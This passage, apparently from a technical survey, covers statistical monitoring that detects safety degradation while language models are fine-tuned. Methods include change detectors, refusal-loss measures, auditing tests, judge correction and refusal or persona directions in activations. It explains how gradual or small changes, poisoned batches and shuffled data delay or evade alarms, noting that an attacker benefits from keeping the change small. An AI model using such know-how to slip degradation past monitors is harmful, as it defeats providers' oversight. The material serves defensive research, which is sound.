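With 40 checkpoints and a 1% limit on false alarms, this is ln 40 + ln 100 = ln 4,000, or about 8.29, the same threshold that the m/A bound gave. Their lower bound divides it by a quantity larger than the KL divergence, so it is loose, at only about 29 prompts for a rise to 10%. They also describe a CUSUM for runs of unknown length, whose threshold rises with the logarithm of time. One version would start at 5.1 here, pass 8.29 at the fifth checkpoint and reach 12.5 by the fortieth, which makes early changes quicker to detect and late ones slower.

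The law also assumes that the detector is tuned to the true change. A CUSUM designed for a rise to 5% takes about 24 checkpoints to detect a rise to 4%, compared with 21 for one designed for 4%. One designed for 10% may never detect it, because at 4% each checkpoint lowers the CUSUM statistic on average.

A detector can estimate the new distribution from incoming measurements instead of relying on a guess. In *Quickest Change Detection with Post-Change Density Estimation*, Liang and Veeravalli (2023) prove that two such detectors still achieve the first-order law without any examples of degraded behaviour. One uses a sliding window of recent measurements. Its average evidence falls short of the KL divergence by an amount that shrinks as the window grows, so estimation adds little delay in the long run. But a run of 40 checkpoints is short, and the proof requires independent measurements and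 a fully known healthy distribution.

Ram and Ramdas show that when the designer knows only that the healthy average is at most some limit, the right denominator is the KL divergence from the degraded distribution to the nearest acceptable one. This changes nothing for refusals, because if every rate up to 2% is acceptable, the acceptable rate nearest to 10% is 2%. For harmfulness scores, the nearest acceptable distribution can be much closer to the degraded one than a typical healthy distribution, so detection takes correspondingly longer.

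### Gradual change

So far the failure rate has jumped from one level to another. In *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021), it can keep moving. Let g(n) be the total evidence expected from the first n measurements after the change begins. The law becomes

delay ≈ g⁻¹(ln ARL),

the number of measurements at which the expected evidence reaches the threshold. For a sudden change g(n) is n × KL, which gives back the original law.

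If the failure rate in the running example instead climbs by 0.4 percentage points per checkpoint, from 2% towards 10%, the first checkpoint of the decline adds only 0.02 nats on average, the fifth 0.4 and the tenth 1.3. The total passes the threshold of 8.29 at about the twelfth checkpoint, when the failure rate is 6.8%. A sudden rise to 10% would be detected in only two checkpoints. Making false alarms ten times rarer would add only about one checkpoint to the delay for the gradual rise, because by then each checkpoint adds much more evidence than the early ones did.

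Liang and colleagues analyze a more extreme case, in which the average of a noisy measurement grows exponentially, as case numbers do early in an epidemic. The detection delay then grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the ARL.

Their detector works only if the shape of the decline is known. It also can't use CUSUM's simple recursion, because a new measurement may make an earlier starting point look more likely than the previous best one. The monitor therefore has to recompute the evidence for every possible starting point, which is trivial with 40 checkpoints. An ordinary CUSUM may be good enough. Based on its average evidence, one designed for a 5% failure rate would reach the threshold at about the thirteenth checkpoint of the same decline, only one checkpoint later than their detector.

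For a gradual decline, the failure rate at the alarm is often more informative than the delay. Suppose the rate rose from 2% to 10% over the whole run along a quartic curve, the shape that Springer and colleagues predict for damage early in training. The alarm would come at about checkpoint 35. This is a long delay, but the failure rate would have been below 3% for more than half of it and about 6.7% at the alarm, much the same as in the linear decline. If the provider's tolerance were 5%, the run would have exceeded it for only about three checkpoints.

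Evidence can also fade, for example when a model recovers after a block of bad data. Liang and colleagues show that detection still works in theory if the evidence per measurement shrinks slowly enough, but not if it shrinks like 1/n or faster. In a short run, a brief lapse can end before the detector has enough evidence. If the failure rate is 10% at a single checkpoint and then returns to normal, a CUSUM that stood at zero detects the lapse at that checkpoint only 12% of the time.

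### Prompts, steps and computing cost

A delay of 100 prompts can correspond to different amounts of training. The provider could run all 100 at one checkpoint, with the weights fixed, or spread them over 20 optimiser steps, during which the model may get worse. Counting the delay in prompts therefore shows how much evidence the detector needs, but not how far training goes before the alarm, which is measured in steps.

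Suppose the model writes 50 answers of 200 tokens at a checkpoint, or 10,000 tokens in all. Ten optimiser steps on batches of 100 examples with 500 tokens each process 500,000 tokens, and training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as generating text. Generating the answers would therefore take less than 1% as much computation as those ten steps, although generation usually uses the hardware less efficiently and the judge needs computation too. If training continues while the judge runs, the steps taken in that time add to the delay.

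### Dividing a prompt budget

In the running example, a run has 400 optimiser steps and the provider can use 2,000 probe prompts. The provider could split these into 400 checks of five prompts, four checks of 500, or anything in between. More frequent checks detect a large change sooner, but they also create more chances of a false alarm, so they need a higher threshold under the m/A bound.

The table gives the approximate average delay in optimiser steps, with false alarms limited to 1% of healthy runs. The delay includes the wait for the next check, which averages half an interval. The CUSUM is designed for 4% in the first delay column and for 10% in the other two.

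| Schedule | Threshold | Rise to 4% | Rise to 10% | Rise to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 prompts every step | 40,000 | 250 | 25 | 3 |
| 50 prompts every 10 steps | 4,000 | 205 | 22 | 5 |
| 200 prompts every 40 steps | 1,000 | 185 | 24 | 20 |
| 500 prompts every 100 steps | 400 | 170 | 50 | 50 |

When the change is severe, almost all of the delay is the wait for the next check, so frequent checks detect it much sooner. When the change is slight, the detector needs about 1,000 prompts on any schedule, and infrequent checks detect it somewhat sooner because they use a lower threshold. Checking every ten steps is a sensible compromise here because it is close to the best schedule for the two larger changes, and no schedule detects the smallest one quickly.

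Industrial statisticians have generally favoured small, frequent checks. Reynolds and Stoumbos compared ways of monitoring a production line where each item passes or fails inspection. They found that updating a CUSUM after every item detects a change sooner than grouping items into samples first. They could calculate each chart's false-alarm behaviour exactly, so frequent updates did not carry the penalty of the cautious m/A bound. A provider with enough healthy runs to tune the threshold would lose less by checking often than the table suggests.

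Combining data over longer periods can delay alarms in other fields too. *The effect of temporal aggregation level in social network monitoring* describes simulations of a network of 20 people whose rate of communication suddenly rises. When the monitor counted messages in every period, most of the successful alarms came within two periods of the rise. When it totaled them over 20 periods, more than half of the successful alarms came over ten periods late.

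Letting the number of prompts per check vary with the evidence can be more efficient than fixing it. *Control charts applying a sequential test at fixed sampling intervals* describes a chart that runs a sequential test at each sampling time and keeps sampling until the evidence is clear one way or the other. This chart was more efficient than a CUSUM with fixed sampling intervals, and about as efficient as one that takes its next sample sooner when the evidence looks suspicious.

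Fine-tuning suits this idea unusually well because a checkpoint doesn't change while the monitor tests it. If a CUSUM jumps from zero to 4.2 after 50 prompts, the provider can immediately test the same checkpoint on 100 new prompts. A model with a 10% failure rate would add 8.4 nats on average, enough for an alarm without another optimiser step. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because every bet is still fair and the detector still opens only one new game per checkpoint. Most healthy checkpoints wouldn't need the extra prompts.

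### What delay costs

If nobody uses the model before the run ends, a late alarm wastes only computation. Suppose a 400-step run degrades to a 10% failure rate at step 100 and the monitor checks every ten steps. The alarm comes at about step 122 on average, so stopping there saves about 278 steps. Rolling back to the last safe checkpoint discards about 27 steps of training. If the failure rate rises only to 4%, the alarm comes at about step 305. Stopping then saves about 95 steps, and the rollback discards more than half the run.

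*Economically Optimum Design of Cusum Charts* models a factory's long-run average cost of inspection, false alarms and faults as a function of the detector's sample size, sampling interval and threshold, then searches for the combination with the lowest cost. A fine-tuning provider could do the same with the costs of prompts, interrupting healthy runs and wasted training steps.

Delay can cause harm when people use checkpoints during the run, such as when a service keeps updating a live model. The provider can prevent much of this harm by releasing each checkpoint only after the detector has measured the next few. A hold long enough for the detector to take five measurements after a sudden rise to 10% would catch 97% of such rises before anyone used the degraded model. Holding checkpoints back doesn't help in reinforcement learning if the model can affect real systems during training, because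 it acts before any check.

A small rise in the rate of harmful answers can do more harm before the alarm than a large one, because it takes longer to detect. Suppose a live checkpoint receives 1,000 harmful requests per optimiser step and the monitor checks every ten steps. A rise from 2% to 50% produces 480 extra harmful answers per step for about five steps, or about 2,400. A rise to 10% produces about 1,800. A rise to 4% adds only 20 per step but lasts about 205 steps, producing about 4,100. An attacker therefore has a reason to keep the change small.

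## Measuring the training data, the loss and the model's answers

A detector is limited by the statistic it monitors. The running example has used refusal counts, but a provider could instead monitor the training examples, the loss, the gradients or a judge's scores for the model's answers. A useful statistic must change when safety falls, stay steady in healthy runs while the model learns new tasks and styles, and require little enough compute to be measured often. Effective rank, for example, required little compute and changed when safety fell, but it set off a false alarm in every healthy run.

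### Weight drift and risk scores

Harmful examples can be looked for first in the training data, before the model learns from them. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang and colleagues propose a risk score that estimates how far a single example would push the weights towards harm.

The score depends on two directions in weight space. For the harmful direction, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on 3,000 unsafe answers and recorded how the weights had moved. For the safe direction, they trained it on a set of comparisons between safer and less safe answers. They then fine-tuned three models on harmless instructions and tracked the drift

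d(t) = ⟨θₜ − θ₀, V⟩,

which is the distance that the weights have travelled along a direction V of length 1. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the drift along the harmful direction grew throughout the run while safety fell. The drift along the safe direction stayed near zero or dipped slightly below it.

In a run with Qwen3-8B, the harmful drift rose from 0 to about 6 while a safety score slipped from 5 to 4. The drift then slowed as the safety score collapsed to below 1. The drift therefore rose well before most of the safety loss, and computing it takes only arithmetic on the weights, without prompts or a judge. How stable it stays in a healthy run is unknown, because all of these runs lost safety. A healthy run also moves the weights, and some of that movement may lie along the harmful direction. A single drift threshold would not suit every run either, since Llama-3.1-8B declined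 fairly evenly on one of the two datasets, without a late collapse.

To score a training example z, the method computes the change ΔWₘ(z) that one gradient step on z would make to each weight matrix m, and then adds up

score(z) = Σₘ ⟨ΔWₘ(z) / ‖ΔWₘ(z)‖, V_harm,m − V_safe,m⟩.

Dividing by the length of the change leaves only its direction. To a first approximation, a step on z points towards the harmful model if that model gives z's answer a higher probability than the starting model does. An innocent-looking answer can therefore score high if it is the kind the harmful model tends to give.

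To test the scores, Wang and colleagues ranked the examples in a harmless dataset by score, took five groups of 1,000 at points from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully after training on groups from Dolly. For the last row, they scored the examples with Qwen3-8B and trained the larger Qwen3-32B.

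| Model | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Harm fell steadily from the first group to the last in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and harmful direction. No competing method produced this pattern in more than one of six cases. However, a simpler method, a ready-made safety classifier that just reads each example, worked nearly as well for finding only the worst examples. Its average gap between the top and bottom groups was 44 percentage points, compared with 50 for the risk score.

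These results are probably somewhat optimistic. The scoring relies partly on a checkpoint from a pilot run that has already drifted towards harm, where further drift does the most damage. With a less sensitive checkpoint, the figure for Qwen3-8B's top group dropped from 71% to 38%. In a few cases, Wang and colleagues rejected the most sensitive checkpoint because its scores predicted the damage poorly. A provider with a new customer's dataset could not make that choice without first training on the data and measuring the harm.

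### Looking for poisoned batches

A change detector can monitor the average score of each batch. Suppose a customer uploads 10,000 examples, the software trains on them in batches of 100, and harmful examples score one standard deviation higher than clean ones on average. The average of a clean batch then has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations. An entirely harmful batch raises the average by ten standard errors, which is enough to trigger an alarm. If only a tenth of each batch is harmful from some point on, the average rises by one standard error, which adds about 0.5 nats of evidence per batch. Limiting false alarms to 1% over 100 batches requires a threshold of 9.2 nats under the m/A bound, so detection would take about 18 batches.

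Shuffling the data removes the change-point, so an alarm can use only the overall level of the scores. If a tenth of the dataset is harmful, the average of all 10,000 scores is about ten standard errors higher than it would be for a clean version of the same dataset. But the provider has no clean version to compare it with, and the averages of two harmless datasets could easily differ by that much because they cover different topics.

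The provider can partly get around this by scoring the examples in upload order, before shuffling, but that works only if the bad examples are close together in the file. An online detector also adds little here, because the scores come from reference weights fixed in advance, so the provider can score the whole dataset before the run and inspect the highest-ranked examples. Online detection is more useful when the data arrive during training, as when a service keeps updating a model on new conversations.

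Scoring requires gradients at two sets of weights, which takes roughly two extra passes through the data. That would triple the computation for a single-pass run. Using an 8-billion-parameter model to score the data for a 32-billion-parameter one would reduce the extra computation to about half a pass of the larger model.

It is also unclear how well the score detects deliberate poisoning. Wang and colleagues used it to rank harmless data by the damage they cause, but did not test it on backdoor examples, which might push the weights in a quite different direction.

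### Training loss and gradient size

The training loss takes no extra computation to measure, but it isn't sensitive to safety. It falls whether the model is learning good answers in a healthy run or harmful ones in a poisoned run.

Accuracy on the customer's task can be just as uninformative about safety. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B to classify the sentiment of short texts and mixed harmful examples into the data. Before fine-tuning, the model classified 94.0% of test texts correctly and gave harmful answers to 35.0% of 700 harmful prompts. With 5% harmful examples, accuracy rose to 98.5% and the share of harmful answers rose to 42.5%. With 50% harmful examples, accuracy was still 97.3%, but the share of harmful answers was 54.6%.

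The loss also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to harm. Wang and colleagues found that answers of four to nine tokens had losses between 2 and 12, while most longer answers had losses between 1 and 4. The first token of an answer and an unexpectedly early end are both hard to predict, and a short answer has few other tokens to bring the average loss down. High losses produce large gradients, so a batch of short answers can look alarming even when it is harmless. When Wang and colleagues grouped examples by answer length, the model trained on the shortest answers, which averaged three tokens, gave harmful answers 1.8% of the time, less often than the models trained on the other groups.

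The gradient norm, the overall size of the weight change indicated by a batch, takes almost as little extra compute to track as the loss because training software often computes it anyway. In the risky–safe–risky run by Rao and colleagues, it spiked at both switches between datasets and was lower throughout the safe phase. They suggest that the model may resist misalignment and therefore need larger updates on risky data. Answer length could be a simpler explanation, since the safe answers were originally much longer than the risky ones and longer answers tend to produce smaller gradients.

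The norm also spiked near step 200, although the data had not changed. An alarm based on the norm would therefore have sounded falsely in the first phase, and again later when the run switched to safer data. A harmless change of topic could well trigger it too.

A spike could still be a good reason to take a better measurement by testing the current checkpoint on fresh harmful prompts instead of waiting for the next scheduled check. The false-alarm guarantee would hold as long as the provider counted the unscheduled checks when setting the threshold.

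### Loss on held-out refusals

A loss is much more informative when the provider measures it on refusals. Take a harmful request xᵢ and a suitable refusal yᵢ, both kept out of the training data. The safety loss is −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ), and its increase since the start of the run is

Δᵢ = log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ₀) − log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ).

If Δᵢ is 0.7, the refusal has become about half as likely. Subtracting the original model's value removes differences in how predictable each refusal was to begin with. The measurement requires no generated answers or judge and can detect a decline before any sampled answer changes.

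The average of Δᵢ over all the refusals can hide serious failures. Suppose 95 refusals out of 100 each improve by 0.1 and the other five each get worse by 1.9. The average change is zero, although each of those five refusals is now nearly seven times less likely. Entesari and Fazlyab prove that, even without gains to cancel the losses, a limit of μ on the average still allows a fraction α of the prompts to worsen by more than τ, as long as ατ is less than μ.

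They recommend limiting the share of refusals that deteriorate too much:

(1/n) Σ 1{Δᵢ > τ} ≤ α.

The experiments use a τ of 0.1 and an α of 5%. Each refusal contributes a 0 or a 1, so the betting methods for failure counts apply directly, with a healthy rate of at most 5% in place of 2%. As with failure counts, the monitor needs fresh prompts at each checkpoint.

Pooling different kinds of prompts can hide failures in the same way. If the 50 prompts at each checkpoint come equally from ten categories of harm, and the failure rate in one category rises from 2% to 50%, the overall rate rises only to 6.8%. A detector that pools the prompts would need about five checkpoints to detect the rise. Ten separate detectors, averaged so that the 1% limit on false alarms still holds, would need about two. This assumes a healthy model fails on at most 2% of prompts in every category.

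Counting harmful answers can also miss an increase in severity. When Entesari and Fazlyab trained Qwen-3.5-9B on poisoned maths data with their protective method, the share of harmful answers rose only from 54.6% to 54.8%. But the 90th percentile of a classifier's harm probabilities across prompts rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on average, though it varied considerably between seeds.

Their method corrects each optimiser step that would otherwise push too many safe answers past the limit, rather than monitoring the run. In the sentiment task with 50% poisoned data, it kept harmful answers at 34.0%, compared with 54.6% for ordinary training. This is indirect evidence that the safety loss is sensitive, since limiting it also reduced harmful answers. The correction roughly doubles the time per step because it needs gradients. A monitor needs only the loss, which takes about a third as much computation,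 so checking a batch of the same size every ten steps would add about 3% to the run's computation.

The same experiments suggest that measuring the loss on safe answers to assorted questions is no substitute for measuring it on refusals of clearly harmful requests. Before the poisoned runs, Entesari and Fazlyab trained each model on 5,000 answers that a public dataset labels as safe. That training lowers the loss on such answers, so a monitor using similar ones would presumably have reported an improvement. Yet the harmful share rose from 55.3% to 78.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 43.4% to 54.6% for Qwen-3.5-9B.

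Even when the reference answers are proper refusals, the safety loss can rise without the model becoming less safe. For example, a model fine-tuned to be brief may start refusing in three words, which would make the long reference refusals less likely. Sampling the model's own answers avoids this problem but takes more compute.

### Comparing the answers of two models

The most direct evidence comes from what the model writes. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a sequential test that compares an original model M with a changed model M′. Both models answer the same prompts, and a scoring function B gives each answer a number from 0 to 1, such as its toxicity. A small neural network φ learns from earlier batches to tell the two models' scores apart. The sceptic then bets that it will succeed on the next batch of b prompts,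 with the payoff

Sₜ = ∏ᵢ [1 + φₜ₋₁(B(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))) − φₜ₋₁(B(xᵢ, M′(xᵢ)))] / e^ε.

The product runs over the b prompts. φ stays strictly between −½ and ½, so the payoff is always positive. The test reports a change when the sceptic's fortune reaches 1/α.

The tolerance ε sets how much change is acceptable. Richter and colleagues measure the distance between the two models as the largest average difference in φ that any network of the chosen type could find. If this distance is at most ε, each factor in the product has an expected value of at most

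(1 + ε) / e^ε ≤ 1.

The fortune is then an e-process, and the chance of ever reporting a change is at most α. With ε = 0, the test checks for any difference.

Richter and colleagues tried the exact version on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-1.1-7B, all safety-trained chat models. They fine-tuned each model on 50,000 unsafe answers and saved ten corrupted checkpoints along the way. The models then continued the openings of texts from a public collection, and Perspective, an automated service, rated the toxicity of the continuations. Each test set α at 5% and used up to 2,000 prompts in batches of 100, and they repeated it 48 times per checkpoint. Even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original model set off the alarm in almost 80% of the tests. The test needed fewer prompts to detect more heavily corrupted checkpoints, often only a few hundred. The results for the other two models were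 similar.

To measure false positives, they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds to generate the answers. In 24 tests per model, each with up to 4,000 prompts, the false-positive rate stayed below 5%. They also compared each corrupted Llama checkpoint with itself. Nine of the ten produced no false positives in 24 tests, and the other produced two. These results fit the guarantee, but there were too few tests to confirm it independently. A method with a true false-positive rate of 10% would still produce no false positives in 24 tests about 8% of the time.

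For the tolerance test, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on five mixtures of ordinary tasks, such as translation and mathematics. All five increased its average toxicity. One mixture, which included describing code and detecting stereotypes, made it more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. They first set the tolerance, ε, to 0.0038, the distance between the original model and the same model with different sampling settings. The test then detected all five changes every time within 4,000 prompts. At higher tolerances, it detected them less often, as intended.

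At two tolerance settings that should have permitted the change, one of the five models still set off the alarm in 3 of 24 tests. If the true false-positive rate were 5%, three or more alarms would occur about 12% of the time. The alarms may also have been correct, because the true distance in these tests may have been larger than the estimate. In a separate check, the estimated distances for two corrupted checkpoints kept rising as the network received more data. The tolerance ε is therefore hard to set, because its meaning depends on the network and how much data it has received. A limit such as "at most 2% harmful answers" is much easier to explain and defend.

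### Following a model that keeps changing

Richter and colleagues compared two fixed models. During a training run, the current checkpoint replaces M′ at each check. The guarantee still holds if "healthy" means that every checkpoint is within ε of the original model, because each bet then remains fair or unfavourable given the past.

A single sequence of bets would be slow to detect a late change, so the provider can turn the test into an e-detector, with Sₜ as the payoff at each checkpoint. For a run of 40 checkpoints and a 5% limit on false alarms, the e-detector needs a threshold of 800, compared with 20 for the single sequence.

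If the network φ learns from all the earlier checkpoints, most of its examples come from the healthy phase, where there may be little to learn except noise. The provider could give more weight to recent checkpoints, or train the network beforehand on answers from deliberately damaged runs. Neither choice weakens the guarantee on false alarms, provided that the provider fixes each version of the network before applying it to the new answers.

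As it stands, the test also reacts when the model becomes less toxic. If φ can only increase with the toxicity score and the sceptic bets only that the new scores are higher, the sceptic will lose money when the scores shift downwards. Richter and colleagues did not test this variant, but the proof that the bets are fair would still apply.

The test takes a moderate amount of computation. The original model has to answer each prompt only once, so the provider can store its answers for a large pool of prompts and reuse them across customers, but each new checkpoint has to generate its own answers. At 50 prompts per checkpoint, a test that needs 500 prompts would take ten checkpoints. In the running example, simple failure counts detect a rise from 2% to 10% with about 100 prompts. They need fewer prompts mainly because they use direct harmful requests, which expose a loss of refusals more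 clearly than openings that the model only has to continue.

No single set of prompts detects every kind of safety degradation. Rao and colleagues found no strong signal of emergent misalignment on a standard benchmark of harmful requests. They detected it only with their eight harmless questions, sampling 50 answers to each at every check. Because those 400 answers come from only eight prompts, the results may depend heavily on the choice of questions. A monitor for emergent misalignment would need a much larger pool of questions.

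### Errors by automated judges

No provider can have people read thousands of answers during a run, so an automated judge usually decides which ones are harmful. Suppose it flags 90% of harmful answers and, by mistake, 3% of harmless ones. A model with a true failure rate of p then appears to have a rate of

0.9p + 0.03(1 − p).

The judge's errors make a healthy model's true rate of 2% look like 4.7%, and a degraded model's 10% look like 11.7%. With a CUSUM designed for 2% and 10%, the healthy model would then contribute almost zero evidence per checkpoint on average, instead of −2.6 nats, so false alarms would be common. The provider can fix this by setting the healthy limit at 4.7% of the judge's verdicts. But the two measured rates are harder to tell apart than the true ones, so detecting the decline takes about 210 prompts, compared with 100 for a perfect judge.

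Random errors of this kind mostly delay detection. When Richter and colleagues added random noise to the toxicity scores, their test needed more prompts but eventually reached the same detection rates. The test can also work with a judge that is consistently too strict or lenient, because the same judge scores both models.

Errors that change during the run are more dangerous. Fine-tuning may make the answers shorter, more technical or more blunt, and a judge may be worse at assessing the new style. If the judge starts to wrongly label blunt answers as harmful, the detector will raise a false alarm, even if its bets would be fair with accurate labels. If the judge starts to miss harm, the detector may raise no alarm throughout the run. The definition of harm can also introduce this problem. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if the judge scored it below 30 out of 100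 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A model that became both harmful and incoherent could therefore seem to improve.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

A small number of human labels can correct these errors. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's test with a tolerance in this way. Applied to safety, their estimate of the harmful rate would be

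R̂ = hₙ + η(j_N − jₙ).

Here hₙ is the share of n randomly chosen answers that people label harmful, jₙ is the share of the same answers that the judge flags, and j_N is the share it flags among N other answers that nobody has checked. Suppose people label 8% of 100 answers harmful, and the judge flags 11% of those answers and 12% of another 1,000. With η = 1, the estimate is 8% + 12% − 11% = 9%.

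The judge's two rates have the same expected value, so their difference averages zero and the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. A good judge makes the estimate more precise, because its verdicts on the unchecked answers help show whether the 100 checked ones were unusually good or bad. The weight η controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. Zhang and colleagues set it from recent data, so that a judge whose verdicts correlate weakly with the true labels gets a weight near zero. As long as η depends only on past data, the limit on false alarms holds regardless of the judge's accuracy.

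They tested the method on a small model's question-answering errors, not on safety. At each step the monitor received one question with a known answer and 15 that another model had labelled. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error since the start passed its limit at step 280. With true labels alone, the alarm came near step 530. Adding the automatic labels moved it to about step 500. Using GPT-4.1, the strongest judge, with an adaptive η moved it to about step 450, which removed only about a third of the delay after step 280. These tests had a total false-alarm budget of 25%, far looser than the 1% or 5% used above.

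As in the original test, Zhang and colleagues monitored a fixed model on changing data, and their statistic is an average since the start, so it responds slowly to a late decline. They mention a related method by Csillag and colleagues that combines the same correction with e-values for change-point detection. This method might suit a fine-tuning run better.

The number of labels needed is a more practical obstacle. An alarm at step 450 used about 450 true labels. Over a run of 40 checkpoints, that is about 11 human labels per checkpoint, and the run would have to wait for them or continue with an unfinished measurement. A provider might make better use of its reviewers by having them check the judge on answers from earlier fine-tuned models, both healthy and degraded, and using the results to set the healthy limit. During the run, reviewers would then need to check only enough answers to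 notice if the judge had started making different mistakes.

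## Measuring activations

A provider can do without generated answers and judges by measuring activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. At each layer, a model with 7 to 9 billion weights represents every token as a vector of roughly 4,000 numbers. A single pass through the prompt produces these vectors before the model generates any text, so the measurement takes little compute and doesn't depend on which answer the model samples. But the numbers have no fixed meaning, and fine-tuning can change how the model uses them.

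### From contrasting prompts to a direction

To find the direction for some property, researchers compare two sets of prompts that differ mainly in that property, such as harmful and harmless requests. They record the activation at one layer, usually at the last token of the prompt, and average it over each set. If h̄₊ and h̄₋ are the two averages, the direction is

d = (h̄₊ − h̄₋) / ‖h̄₊ − h̄₋‖,

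a vector of length 1 that points from one average to the other. To measure a checkpoint, the monitor averages its activations over a probe set and computes the projection s = h̄ · d, which is how far the average lies along d. The monitored statistic is the change in s since the start of the run.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the average was (4, 1) for harmful requests and (1, −3) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so d = (0.6, 0.8). If fine-tuning moves the average for harmful requests from (4, 1) to (3, 0), the projection falls from 3.2 to 1.8. If the average moves to (8, −2) instead, the projection is still 3.2, although the activations have changed much more. Most changes to activations don't affect the projection, which is useful because fine-tuning is meant to change the model.

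A direction that separates two sets of prompts may have no effect on the model's behaviour, but there is good evidence that such a direction can control refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) recount in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* that Arditi and colleagues found a single one in each of 13 open models. Removing it from the activations nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse.

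### Drift of the refusal direction

A monitor can keep the original refusal direction and project every checkpoint's activations onto it, or extract the direction again from each checkpoint and measure its angle to the original. Asif and Amiri (2026) did both in *RefusalGuard*, using a small set of directions instead of one. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples, the projection for harmful prompts fell and the new directions turned away from the original ones as the attack success rate rose.

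Ordinary data causes drift too. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained three models for ten passes through a mixture of reasoning problems and general dialogue. They tracked the cosine between the new and original refusal directions, which is 1 if the two coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine fell throughout training, fastest during the first pass. Penalizing movement along the original direction reduced the loss of safety, which suggests that drift is one cause of that loss.

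Drift is still a poor alarm, because it also occurs when a model becomes safer. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral-7B on three harmless tasks in succession: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. In some runs they added 500 safety examples, mostly refusals of harmful requests, to each task's 5,000 examples. In others they used the same 500 examples only to keep the model's outputs close to those of the original model. The table gives averages over three task orders.

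| Training of Mistral-7B | Cosine with the original refusal direction | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 52.1% |
| Tasks only | 0.74 | 69.6% |
| Tasks and safety examples | 0.72 | 1.0% |
| Tasks, with outputs kept close to the original | 0.98 | 46.7% |

The direction turned by about the same angle whether the model ended up complying with 70% of harmful requests or with 1%, so an alarm based on the cosine would have given about the same reading for both runs. In Llama-3-8B, training with safety examples also made refusals depend less on the direction. Removing the direction extracted from the trained model eliminated only 6% of its refusals, compared with 69% in the original model.

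A cosine near 1 does not mean that the model is still safe either. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared 20 fine-tuned checkpoints with their original models and found only a weak association between the cosine and the loss of safety. Some models whose direction had hardly changed had still become less safe. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can shift the layer and the token position at which researchers find the direction, which may partly explain the weak association.

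A threshold on the angle may also have little room to separate harmful from harmless fine-tuning. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful fine-tuning turned representations related to harmfulness by 54° on average. The cosines for Mistral's harmless tasks correspond to about 43° without safety examples and 44° with them. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the directions differ slightly. An alarm based on the projection onto the original direction has the advantage that it could react only to a fall. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked only re-extracted directions, so their results don't show whether such an alarm would have gone off during the run that made Mistral safer.

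### Persona vectors

Researchers can find directions for character traits in the same way. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with whatever they say) and a tendency to make up facts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The model answers questions, sometimes with instructions to show the trait and sometimes with instructions to avoid it. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two groups of answers.

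*Persona vectors* also uses these directions to predict how training will change a model's personality. For each training example, the method compares the activations for the example's answer with those for the answer the original model would have given to the same prompt. It then projects the difference onto the persona vector to get a score. If a dataset's average score for evil is high, training on it is likely to make the model more malicious, and the provider can inspect or remove the highest-scoring examples.

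This method needs no gradients, unlike the risk score in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, but the original model has to generate an answer to every training prompt. The provider can apply either method before the run begins.

### Seven directions at every checkpoint

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues tested activation monitoring on whole fine-tuning runs in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They used seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that called for it and five that called for its opposite. They paired each prompt with the same 30 questions, which gave 150 activations for the trait and 150 for its opposite. The trait's direction was the difference between the two averages. They extracted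 all seven directions before fine-tuning and kept them fixed.

Every ten steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, on subjects from neural networks to loneliness. They averaged the activations at one layer, projected the average onto the seven directions and subtracted the starting values. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicted the rate of misaligned answers from the seven differences. The monitor flagged a checkpoint if the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

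The monitor takes little compute to run, but its random forest must first learn from checkpoints whose actual rate is known. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each of four models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, on four calibration datasets, using three random seeds for each: insecure code, bad medical advice, school maths, and a mostly harmless mixture that included compliance with some harmful requests. At each of the 624 resulting checkpoints, the model answered 72 open-ended questions and GPT-4o judged the answers, almost 45,000 in all.

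The test used three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. The 36 test runs produced 468 checkpoints. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of the model's answers were misaligned, and 217 checkpoints met this threshold. The table compares monitors that use different inputs.

| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
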